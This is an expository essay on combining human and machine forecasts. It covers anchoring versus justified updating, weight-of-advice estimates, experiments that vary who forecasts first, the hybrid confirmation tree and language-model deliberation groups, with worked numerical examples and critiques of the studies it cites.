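The human who moved to 47% had a weight of 0.4. That weight is too low if the human and the machine have separate evidence, and too high if they both read the same encouraging news story. Nobody can tell from the 47% whether the human anchored.

Over many questions, the average weight a person should give the machine's forecast is the best step from the calculation of combination value. In the example where the best step was 0.2 and the first forecaster scored 0.100, someone who always moved 0.3 of the way toward the machine's forecast would give it too much weight but still improve to 0.0988. Moving 0.4 of the way would return the score to 0.100. A better score after seeing advice therefore doesn't rule out anchoring.

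In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) criticizes two 2022 experiments in which Rastogi and colleagues ignored this distinction. The researchers showed online workers an AI's predictions of whether students would pass a class and asked the workers to make their own. They told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose the training examples to match that figure. But in the second experiment, the AI was about 60% accurate on the main task. Workers who saw its predictions did worse than unaided workers on the cases it got wrong, and the researchers attributed this to anchoring bias.

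Collins objects that the workers had good reason to believe the 85%, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time alone, believes the AI is right 85% of the time, and treats the two answers as separate evidence. When they disagree, the odds favour the AI's answer by 0.85/0.15 × 0.4/0.6, or about 3.8 to 1, so the worker should follow the AI and will then share its mistakes. Workers with AI advice also did much better than unaided workers on the cases the AI got right, so overall the advice made little difference.

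To tell anchoring from updating, researchers need to record the person's forecast before the advice, the machine's forecast and the outcome, on enough questions to estimate how much weight the machine's forecast deserved. They also need to record what participants knew about the machine's accuracy and sources, since people can't be expected to use a weight they had no way to work out. It also helps to include a group that sees numbers it knows are random. Any movement towards those numbers is anchoring, and researchers can compare it with the movement towards the machine's forecasts.

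People often adjust their forecasts too little toward the machine's. An interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. They sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true, and they did worse than the AI would have done alone. The researchers compared participants' answers with those of an ideal reasoner and distinguished between overestimating the accuracy of private information and "AI neglect", which is giving the AI's evidence too little weight.

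These mistakes can produce the same final forecast. Suppose the human's evidence justifies 33%, the machine's justifies 80%, and the evidence is separate, so the right answer is 67%. An overconfident person who starts at 25% and then uses the machine's forecast correctly ends at 57%. A person who starts correctly at 33% but discounts the machine's evidence by a third, counting its likelihood ratio of 4 as 8/3, also ends at 57%. Their blind forecasts would differ, though. The first person needs calibration training, and the second needs to see the machine's record.

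The weight of advice can also change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people were generally more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when the adviser included a confidence interval. The effect didn't depend on the width of the interval, the quality of the advice or whether people knew the adviser's past performance. Adding intervals to machine forecasts may therefore raise the weight of advice without making the forecasts more accurate, and a recovery formula that uses the old weight will then give wrong answers.

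### How far forecasters moved in a tournament

In 2019, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested this design on world events. The SAGE team randomly assigned 547 forecasters to three groups. The first saw news and charts of past data, the second also saw a statistical model's forecast, and the third could adjust the model's settings. A separate control group of 538 people used another platform and saw neither charts nor machine forecasts. Of the 398 questions, 177 had charts and machine forecasts available.

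Benjamin and colleagues report Brier scores, on the original 0-to-2 scale, of 0.3065 for the best official version of SAGE and 0.3398 for the best control version. This improvement of about 10% is for the whole system, which also weighted and recalibrated forecasts differently from the control. Applying SAGE's human-aggregation method to the control group's forecasts accounts for about 0.010 of the 0.033 difference. Adding the SAGE forecasters' own forecasts brings the total to 0.032, and pooling in the machine forecasts adds only the remaining 0.001.

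The middle step, worth 0.022, can't be credited to the machine's advice alone, because SAGE's best version used forecasts from both the SAGE group and the control group, which doubled the number of people. More than a third of the added forecasters never saw a machine forecast. In a more direct comparison, on questions that the team's strongest model covered, crowds who saw machine forecasts scored 6% better than crowds who didn't. Adding the machine forecasts at the pooling stage improved scores by another 2% to 3%. None of these separate effects was statistically significant.

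Access to machine forecasts helped the skilled forecasters but not the average ones. This fits the estimates in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020), which used data from the same platform, SAGE, to measure how far the machine's forecasts moved people. SAGE hadn't recorded what people thought before they saw the machine's forecast, so the researchers used forecasts from people who saw only the charts as a stand-in for the initial forecasts of those who also saw the machine's. They then estimated the weight that would turn the first group's distribution of forecasts into the second's.

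The average weight of advice was 0.14. In the running example, this would move the human from 25% to about 33%. More skilled forecasters gave the machine a weight of about 0.15 and less skilled ones about 0.07. The more skilled group also moved further on questions where the machine was outperforming most people, while the less skilled group showed no clear sign of recognizing those questions. Both groups gave the machine more weight when it supported what they already thought.

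The variance of the forecasts provides a rough check on the weight of 0.14. If everyone moves the same fraction w of the way towards one number, the variance is multiplied by (1 − w)². It was 0.073 without the machine's forecast and 0.052 with it, which implies a weight of 0.16. (The paper appears to have swapped the labels for the two variances, since its own model predicts a fall.) Both estimates describe groups, so we can't tell from them what any one person would have said without the machine, or whether someone distrusted the machine or was sure of their own forecast.

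A weight of 0.14 looks too low for individual accuracy. On 153 questions, the two models that Benjamin and colleagues compared with people did better than a simple average of human forecasts, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it. However, when Abeliuk and colleagues simulated everyone trusting the machine more, the losses on questions with poor machine forecasts were larger than the gains on questions with good ones. The low weight also helped the pool, because people's forecasts still contained most of their independent information when SAGE combined them.

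### The same weight whether or not people know something

A good average weight can still be wrong on nearly every question. For the earlier planner, whose forecasts are useful only during promotions, the best weight of advice is 0.2 in promotion weeks and 1 in ordinary weeks. A planner who always uses 0.6 follows the machine too closely in promotion weeks and not closely enough in ordinary ones.

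*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* found that, in its first demand-prediction experiment, people tended to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using much the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information. This habit, which the paper calls naïve advice weighting, raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The remedy described earlier, telling people which data the algorithm used, worked even though people couldn't see how the algorithm turned that data into a prediction.

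Naïve advice weighting makes the final forecast worse, but it makes the planner's first forecast easier to recover. If the planner's weight is 0.6 every week, the recovery formula returns the first forecast, and a trained model could then use it in promotion weeks and ignore it in other weeks. In practice people only tend towards a constant weight, so the recovered forecasts would be approximate. A planner who learned to use the machine well would make better final forecasts, but their first forecasts would be harder to recover.

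### Good and poor assistants

A language model can give a forecast and also discuss the question. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 991 online participants in November 2023. Each person forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including a stock index, the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea and the number of commercial flights in operation. Participants had to use their language-model assistant at least once and could then consult it as much as they liked.

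Two groups had GPT-4 Turbo, without internet access. The researchers prompted the model to follow the practices of superforecasters for one group, and to be overconfident and neglect base rates for the other. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast. The researchers measured errors in units of the control group's spread on each question.

| Measure | Control | Good assistant | Poor assistant |
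|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average individual error, without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group median, without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The two assistants improved individual accuracy by 24% and 28%, and the difference between them wasn't significant. One question, about bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the computing power on its network), had a large influence on this result. Many people gave answers that were far too low, and Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that some confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin. The median answer in the group with the poor assistant was about 100,000 times higher, which was much closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the poor one by 29%.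 The researchers hadn't planned to exclude it, but their explanation is plausible, and helping someone understand a question is different from helping them forecast.

Even without that question, an assistant designed to be bad helped. When the researchers asked it directly for forecasts, its answers were 471% too high for refugees and migrants and 46% too high for flights. Yet people who used it had slightly smaller errors than the control group on refugees and migrants, and much smaller errors on flights. They may have got a sense of scale from the conversation without copying the number, or the assistant may have given them different numbers. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing quantities and uncertainty may itself have helped.

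The last two rows come from a test of whether sharing an assistant makes the crowd less accurate by making its members' forecasts too similar. The direction of the result depends on whether the bitcoin question is included. Without it, the poor assistant reduced the average individual error but made the median worse, which could happen if it prevented wild guesses while shifting everyone's forecasts in the same direction. However, the paper's description could mean either the error of the median forecast or the median of the individual errors, and only the first measures the crowd's accuracy.

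The experiment can't show whether people kept their private information. The researchers don't describe any forecasts participants made before seeing the advice, so readers can't calculate the weight of advice. Most participants probably knew little about these quantities that the model didn't, so they had little private information to lose. The control group also had an assistant, so the 24% and 28% gains are relative to people using a weaker chatbot, not people working alone.

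### Better than the person, worse than the machine

Studies outside forecasting show a similar gap between helping people and making the best use of both the person and the machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, 2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments on tasks such as classifying images and spotting fake reviews. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

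Differences here are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average performances divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone, and beat the human by 0.46 when the human was better alone. Showing people the AI's confidence or explanations made no significant difference.

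One of the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues include used the same design for different tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. When classifying photos of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

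That may be true, but for numerical forecasts a fixed weight would produce the same pattern. In the earlier example, one party has an error spread of 1, the other has a spread of 1.5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Suppose the human always gives the AI a weight of 0.4. If the AI is the better forecaster, the final error variance is 1.19, which is worse than the AI's 1.00 but much better than the human's 2.25. If the human is the better forecaster, the final error variance is 0.94, which is better than either forecaster alone. The human does better in the second case because 0.4 is closer to the best weight there, not because of any judgement about when to trust the AI.

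Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeat the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues checked just 30 papers at each stage by hand, and the studies differ so much that neither average reliably predicts how a particular forecasting team would do.

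The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. In forecasting, for example, the machine could estimate how often similar events have happened, and the person could judge what is unusual about this case. That finding is only an association, and *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) points out that comparing average performance with and without AI can't explain why a combination works. A combination that does worse than the AI alone may still include private information that would be useful if weighted differently.

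People may also do badly in these experiments because they have no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the right answers during the task. When participants had both explanations and this feedback, the combination tended to beat the better party by 0.30, though the interval includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, it did worse than the better party by 0.31. This evidence is only suggestive, because none of the experiments varied feedback directly and only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback.

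If it holds, it is a problem for forecasters, who may wait months to learn whether the machine was right. A platform could shorten the wait by training people on recently resolved questions, with forecasts the machine made before the outcomes were known.

### What a person can do with reasons

A person can receive the machine's reasons as well as its number, which makes shared evidence easier to spot than it is for a pooling formula that receives only the two forecasts. Suppose the human at 25% and the machine at 80% have both read the story that doubles the odds. If the machine gives only its number, the human can't tell whether to move to 57% or 40%. If it also lists the story among its reasons, the human can count only the machine's other evidence and reach the correct 40%.

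Taken together, the facts behind two forecasts can also imply an outcome that neither forecast reflects. Suppose an analyst forecasting a budget vote knows that two members of the governing coalition will switch sides but thinks its majority is large, and gives the budget a 90% chance of passing. The machine's forecast is also 90%, based on the correct majority of three votes but with no one switching sides. Any weighted average of the two is 90%, and extremizing would push it higher. An analyst who reads the machine's reasons will see that the two switches turn a majority of three into a defeat by one.

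This design also leaves a person answerable for the forecast. A minister or a hospital may want someone who can explain the number, notice if the machine has misread the question, and take responsibility for the resulting decision. That is a reason to use the design even where a formula would be slightly more accurate.

Holding people accountable for their forecasts can also make them follow the machine too closely. Someone who overrides the official forecast and is wrong has to explain why, while someone who followed it can blame the system. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) proposes that people sometimes adopt algorithmic advice because it has legitimacy in their organization, and not only because they think it is better informed. This pressure is strongest when a person disagrees with the machine, which is also when their private information could change the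 forecast most. Requiring people to explain agreement as well as disagreement would at least make the two choices equally demanding.

### Evidence without a probability

If the machine's number causes anchoring, a platform could hide it and show only the evidence. In the running example, the platform would hide the machine's 80% and show the human the news story and the machine's private clue, which also doubles the odds. The human has already counted the story, so the odds go from 1/3 to 2/3 and the forecast from 25% to 40%, which is correct.

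The revised forecast still isn't independent of the machine's, because it now includes the machine's evidence. Averaging it with the machine's 80% would give 60%, which is 20 points too high. Hiding the machine's probability keeps people from anchoring on it, but it doesn't make it safe to pool their forecasts as though they had never seen the machine's evidence.

The machine's choice of evidence can also pull people towards its conclusion. Suppose its private evidence consists of two clues, one that multiplies the odds by 4 and one that halves them. If it shows only the first, the human will go to 57% instead of 40%. A list of facts selected to support the machine's forecast keeps much of the influence of the forecast itself, though it may look more neutral than a probability.

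The Hybrid Forecasting Competition offers some evidence on this choice. One group saw news and charts, and another also saw a model's forecast. On a standardized scale where lower is better, their average scores were almost the same, at 0.051 without the model's forecast and 0.039 with it. The cutoff for the best quarter of scores was −0.472 without it and −0.537 with it. Hiding the forecast therefore didn't improve individual accuracy, and skilled people seem to have done better when they could see it. But a chart of past exchange rates is a much poorer explanation than a language model can give, and individual scores don't measure how much a person's forecast adds to the machine's.

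*AI-augmented predictions* can't settle the question either. Its control assistant gave no forecasts but was also a much weaker model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of hiding the number from the effect of a worse conversation. A proper test would use the same model for everyone and randomly assign people to see its probability or only its evidence. It would collect a blind forecast from each person first, then compare how much the two groups' revised forecasts improve on the machine's. If the people who see only the evidence add more, then seeing the probability kept people from using something they knew.

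## Who forecasts first, and what is recorded

A person who has read the machine's forecast can no longer make a blind one. The order therefore determines which forecasts an organization will have when the question resolves, and it can also change their values.

### Four orders and the numbers they leave behind

Take the human whose own research leads to 25%, and the machine that says 80%.

If the AI goes first, the human sees its forecast of, say, 80% before filing 47%. The record contains only those two numbers, so nobody can tell whether the human would have said 25% without seeing the AI's forecast and moved a long way, or would have said 45% and hardly moved.

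If the human forecasts first, they file 25%, see the machine's 80% and revise to 47%. The record then contains all three numbers, unless the platform overwrites the human's first forecast with the revised one.

If the human and the machine forecast without seeing each other's answers and a formula combines them, the record contains both 25% and 80%, and anyone can later recalculate the combined forecast with different weights. But the human never reads the machine's reasons, so nobody learns how the human would have judged them.

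In the last order, the human and the machine each forecast without seeing the other's forecast, and another judge forecasts only when they disagree. The record therefore includes a third forecast only for disputed questions.

| Order | Numbers in the record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | Machine's forecast, final human forecast | The human's blind forecast |
| Human first, then advice | Human's blind forecast, machine's forecast, revised forecast | Nothing, if the machine was also blind |
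| Both blind, then a formula | Both blind forecasts, the pool | The human's response to the machine's reasons |
| Both blind, then a judge | Both blind forecasts, the judge's forecast on disputed questions | The judge's forecast on the other questions |

The gap in the AI-first record also limits research. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, points out that when people see a recommendation before they first answer, their agreement with it can't show that they adopted it, because they might have given the same answer anyway.

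### Experiments that change the order

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings each X-ray showed. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight gave their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise.

The AI-first group's final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings, and the human-first group's on 89%. This gap was small because most findings were absent and everyone agreed about them. The gap was larger when the AI flagged a finding as present: the AI-first group reported it 71% of the time and the human-first group 65%. The difference came mostly from non-urgent findings. For findings that needed immediate care, the rates were 67% and 65%.

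The display also makes it possible to separate anchoring from justified updating. Radiologists saw the AI's confidence as a percentage, and a red triangle appeared when it reached 60%. A finding at 61% is hardly more likely than one at 59%, so the triangle adds almost no evidence. Yet the AI-first group reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. The human-first group reported 25% and 40%. That group had settled nearly all its answers before any triangle appeared, so its 15-point rise must mostly reflect the X-rays themselves. The other 13 points of the AI-first group's 28-point rise look like anchoring on the triangle.

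People in the human-first group had the opposite problem, changing only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's and keeping their own in about 95% of disagreements. They found the AI useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group.

Accuracy was 91% with the AI first, 90% with the human first and 94% for the AI alone. These figures are not very informative, because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing on any X-ray would have been 93% accurate. The study was also too small to detect modest differences in accuracy.

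Other experiments have produced conflicting results about which order gives better final answers. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians were most accurate and best calibrated when the AI's advice came after their own first diagnosis. These physicians were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect than those who saw it from the start. Their spoken reasoning suggested they had studied the clinical information more thoroughly.

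Yan's experiment helps explain the disagreement, because it varied the quality of the advice as well as its timing. Trainee teachers read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a deliberate error. When the advice was misleading, answering before seeing it multiplied the odds of a correct final answer by 1.91 (95% interval 1.41 to 2.59). When the advice was good, answering first multiplied the odds by 0.82, but the interval of 0.60 to 1.13 is consistent with no effect.

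The better order may therefore depend on how often the machine is wrong. If both estimates were exact, and equal changes in log-odds mattered equally for good and bad advice, answering first would improve accuracy only when more than about 23% of the recommendations were wrong. That threshold is very rough, but it shows why an experiment with 50% bad advice can favour answering first, while a workplace with a better machine can favour seeing the recommendation first.

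People can anchor on their own first answer. When Guo and colleagues asked people to estimate sale prices, those who received an AI prediction without an explanation stayed closer to their first-round estimates than those who received a prediction with an explanation.

Letting people study the evidence before they see the machine's number may help, even if they don't record a forecast. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 289 people made numerical estimates after seeing an anchor and background information. When the anchor came before the background, the average distance between estimate and anchor was 51% of the distance between the anchor and the truth. When the anchor came after the background, the figure was 68%, so the anchor influenced the estimates less.

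A machine can still help early on if it supplies facts. In the team experiment *It Depends on the Timing*, each member held part of the information needed for a product decision, and a chatbot contributed critical information in either the first or second half of the discussion. Teams that received it early made better decisions. A forecasting team could apply both results by sharing the machine's documents at the start and its probability only after everyone has submitted a forecast.

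### When the machine sees the human's answer

Having the human forecast first keeps the human's forecast independent but can bias the machine's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with 70 physicians and a specially prompted version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% on written cases when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 75% without AI, and the AI alone averaged 87%.

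In the human-first group, physicians pasted the case and their own answers into the system. The prompt, quoted in the preprint *From Tool to Teammate*, instructed the model to complete an independent analysis before considering the physician's input, but the model often failed to do so. Everett and colleagues compared 58 of the AI's analyses with the diagnoses that physicians had made alone. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model had seen the physician's answers, compared with 3% when it had not.

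In a record from this group, the second opinion would partly repeat the first, even though both would appear to be blind. Agreement between them would then look like confirmation. Telling the model to ignore the human's forecast isn't enough to prevent this. The platform should run the model on the question alone and store its forecast before starting a second conversation that includes the human's.

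### The hybrid confirmation tree

The hybrid confirmation tree, which the first section introduced, works in three steps:

1. A person and an AI each give a yes or a no without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, that answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who has seen neither answer, decides.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the usual design, in which one person sees the AI's answer and then decides. It used ten existing datasets with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying lesions in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, judging headlines and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The study simulated the tree by pairing different people's unaided answers with the AI's answer to the same case, so no group worked through it together.

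The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), but more than half of the cases come from the rearrest data, where the gain was 5.8 points. Weighting every dataset equally gives an average gain of 3.4 points. In four of the ten datasets, the interval for the gain includes zero.

The tree's accuracy depends partly on who breaks the tie. In the datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, those in the lowest third for unaided accuracy did 8 points better in the tree than with AI advice, and those in the top third did 1.9 points better. But when the tie-breaker came from the lowest third, the tree did 1 to 3 points worse than advice. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for tie-breaking, since only some cases reach that step.

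They also compared the tree with advice that came with explanations, using another 50,390 judgements. By their criterion, the tree did better in 11 of 16 conditions, about the same in two and worse in three. The 11 wins are weaker support than they appear. In three of them, people saw highlighted words, a heatmap or similar examples but never the AI's answer, so they had no advice to follow. In seven of the other eight, the interval for the gain includes zero. The exception is a study of dermatologists, where the tree gained about 3 points. All three losses came from the fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people only 51%, so people could add little as tie-breakers.

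### A worked example

Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI. If all judgements are independent, the tree is right when the first person and the AI are both right, or when exactly one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

accuracy of the tree = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

For advice-taking, let HR be the share of correct opposing advice that a person adopts, and FAR the share of wrong opposing advice that they adopt. Assuming that people never change an answer the AI agrees with,

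accuracy with advice = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − FAR) + (1 − h)a × HR

Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 56% of cases, only the person in 14%, and only the AI in 24%. Each method of combining their forecasts gets the 56% right, so its accuracy depends on how many cases it gets right in the other two groups.

| Method | Both right | Rescued when only the person is right | Rescued when only the AI is right | Accuracy |
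|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, independent judgements | 0.560 | 0.098 | 0.168 | 0.826 |
| One person with AI advice, measured rates | 0.560 | 0.112 | 0.082 | 0.754 |
| Tree, measured rates | 0.560 | 0.066 | 0.170 | 0.796 |
| Always follow the AI | 0.560 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.800 |

The second row uses the average rates Berger and colleagues measured. People adopted 34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of wrong opposing advice. The third row uses the tie-breakers' measured accuracy. They were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, and 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right.

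If the judgements were independent, the second figure would also be about 70%. It is lower because people tend to err on the same cases as the AI. These shared errors lower the tree's accuracy from 0.826, well above the AI's, to 0.796, slightly below it. The calculation is approximate, since correlated errors would also change how often the first person and the AI agree.

The averages across the ten datasets give a similar result without that approximation. The AI was right on 77% of cases, made up of 56% where the first person was also right and 21% where the first person was wrong. On another 13%, only the first person was right. With the measured rates, the tree reaches 77.0%, about the same as the AI alone, and one person with advice reaches 73.5%. The tree's 3.5-point lead over one person with advice is close to the equally weighted average gain.

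*The hybrid confirmation tree* models correlated judgements differently, by assuming that the machine and the second person each copy the first person's answer with some probability. That model can't produce the 47%. If two people are each right 70% of the time and the second copies the first on 30% of cases, the second is right 79% of the time when the first is right, whatever the AI answered. The dependence in the data seems to come from difficult cases that people and machines both get wrong, and blind judgement doesn't prevent those shared errors.

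### Is the comparison fair?

The tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases (the main results give the lower figure as 22%). In the worked example the share is 38%, so the tree uses 1.38 people per case on average, compared with one in the advice design. The tree gives the same answer as a majority vote among two people and the AI, so some of its advantage over a single advised person may come from the extra vote rather than from keeping the judgements blind. A fairer test would use the same amount of human time in both designs, for example by also sending disputed cases in the advice design to a second person.

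As the last row of the table shows, always following the AI is as accurate as the tree at the measured rates and takes no human time. For legal and ethical reasons, Berger and colleagues want a person to approve every decision, and the tree ensures this. But consulting the second person would improve accuracy only if that person's errors were less similar to the AI's than they were on average in these data.

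### Reluctance to follow advice

Advice could fail because people can't tell good advice from bad, or because they are too reluctant to take any. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Correct advice plays the part of the signal. Adopting it is a hit, and adopting wrong advice is a false alarm. Two numbers then describe a person's behaviour:

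discrimination d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

bias c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person adopts good and bad advice equally often. A positive c means they are reluctant to adopt either kind.

The average rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, so people were poor at recognizing good advice and reluctant to take it. Berger and colleagues attribute the tree's advantage to both weaknesses. Their model correctly predicted which method would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

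The same formulas can describe the tie-breakers, who sided with the AI on 71% of disputed cases where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. They were about as good as the advised people at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a d′ of 0.48, which is hardly better. But they had no earlier answer to defend and sided with the AI much more often (c = −0.31), which helped because the AI was usually right in a disagreement. These figures come from averages across datasets, which may hide differences between tasks.

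Being more willing to take advice has limited value when people are this poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice. In the worked example, people with a d′ of 0.43 could reach at most 0.804, and only by adopting 93% of correct advice and 85% of wrong advice, which is almost the same as letting the AI decide.

Better discrimination between correct and wrong advice would help more. In one condition of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people judged faces first and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted them. They adopted 59% of correct opposing advice and 16% of wrong opposing advice, for a d′ of about 1.2. In the worked example, those rates would give an accuracy of 0.819, which is better than the AI alone and doesn't require a second person. People may discriminate this well in face matching because they can check the AI's answer by looking again. Forecasters can't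 check a claim about next year that way, but they can check the facts behind it.

The measured rates also depend on what was recorded. In six of the ten datasets, people had answered the same cases without advice, so Berger and colleagues could see who changed their minds. In the other four, different people worked with and without advice, so the researchers had to estimate adoption from the difference between the two groups.

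### From yes or no to probabilities

Almost none of this evidence concerns forecasts of world events. The ten datasets involve yes-or-no classifications, and only the rearrest task involves predicting the future. *The hybrid confirmation tree* did test the method on two sets of geopolitical questions, 52 from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and 422 from ForecastBench. It counted any human probability above 50% as a yes and used whichever machine cutoff made the tree most accurate. The differences in accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers chose the cutoff on some questions and tested it on others. The tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 10.4 points on the first set and 4.5 on the second, but less accurate than the machine alone on both sets and on the paper's other four datasets.

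On ForecastBench, the machine was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had received market prices and crowd forecasts. It did not see the forecasts of the 500 people in the test, but its answers already included other people's judgement. Part of the gain over three individuals may therefore come from the much larger crowd behind those prices.

A formula can always combine two probabilities, so they don't need a tie-breaker, but the idea of putting extra human effort where the forecasts differ most still applies. If one forecast is the correct probability and nobody knows which, using the simple average instead of the correct forecast adds a quarter of the squared gap between them to the expected Brier score. A gap of 10 points adds 0.0025, and a gap of 40 points adds 0.04, sixteen times as much. A third forecaster can therefore contribute far more when the gap is 40 points. A rule based on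 the size of the gap would also flag the earlier pair of 95% and 55%, which a tree with a 50% cutoff counts as agreement.

Such a rule would still miss questions where the forecasts agree but are both too cautious. The two earlier forecasters who both said 70% should have combined to 84%, but the gap between them was zero, so the rule would not have sent their question to a third forecaster. The third forecaster would also answer only disputed questions, which are probably harder than average, so their record would make them look worse than they are. Sending them a random sample of undisputed questions as well would correct this, and would show how often the first two forecasters agreed when they shouldn't have.

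### Language models that exchange reasons

Machines can also forecast before seeing other forecasts and then revise. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament to groups of three language models. Each model made a forecast with reasons, read all three models' forecasts and reasons, and then made a new forecast. The median was the group's forecast.

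Each group in the experiment contained either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of them. Its members either all received the same three pieces of background information or received one piece each. If discussion works by bringing separate evidence together, it should help most in the groups where each member had only one piece.

Schneider and Schramm scored the forecasts by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.693.

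| Group | Evidence | Before exchange | After exchange | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Split | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Same model | Split | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Same model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Exchanging reasons seemed to help groups of different models by about 4% and did not help copies of one model. The evidence is weak, because only one of the four changes is significant, and it would not be after a standard correction for running four tests. Mixing models helped at least as much before they exchanged anything. The mixed groups' blind median was better than the single-model groups' by 0.042 with split evidence and 0.024 with shared evidence.

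The test of split evidence failed at a more basic level, because giving the models the background information didn't significantly improve their blind forecasts. There may have been little useful evidence to pool, so the study can't show whether models pool useful private evidence well.

The background information also included another model's summary of comments that human forecasters had posted on Metaculus. The models therefore made their first forecasts without access to each other's forecasts, but with access to some human reasoning. Pooling these forecasts with the Metaculus crowd's could count some of the same evidence twice.

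### Keeping both forecasts

Experiments on order suggest that seeing the machine's forecast first can pull people towards it, but that people who answer first may hardly use it. An organization can avoid much of this conflict by storing both the person's blind forecast, made before seeing the machine's, and their revised one. The revised forecast doesn't have to be the final one, so a formula can still use the blind forecast even if the person later gave the machine too much or too little weight.

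The blind forecast is the one to use for measuring independent information and fitting pooling weights. It also remains useful when a developer releases a new model, because the organization can pool the new model's forecasts on open questions with the blind human forecasts it already has. A revised forecast still contains the old model's evidence. Over several years, blind forecasts would also show whether people's own skill was declining as they came to rely on the machine. Good revised forecasts could hide that decline.

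The revised forecast can reflect information that neither blind forecast does. In the earlier budget example, the analyst who read the machine's reasons could forecast a defeat even though both blind forecasts were a 90% chance of passage. The revised forecast is also the only one that shows whether the advice helped.

Recording both a person's blind forecast and their revised one shows how far they moved, which may reveal how sure they were. Suppose that on many questions the human's blind forecast is 25% and the machine's is 80%, and that half of the events happen. Given only these forecasts, the best answer is always 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. Now suppose the human revises to 30% on half of the questions and 70% on the other half, and these revised forecasts are well calibrated. Using them lowers the score to 0.21. But if the record contained only the revised forecasts,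 a 70% that began as 25% would look the same as one that began as 68%.

Storing the first answer, the advice and the final answer can also show what affects the weight of advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved their final estimates about halfway to the AI's on average, a weight of 0.51, and gave its advice more weight under time pressure. Time pressure adds no evidence to the advice, so a pool that assumed a constant weight would misjudge forecasts made in a hurry.

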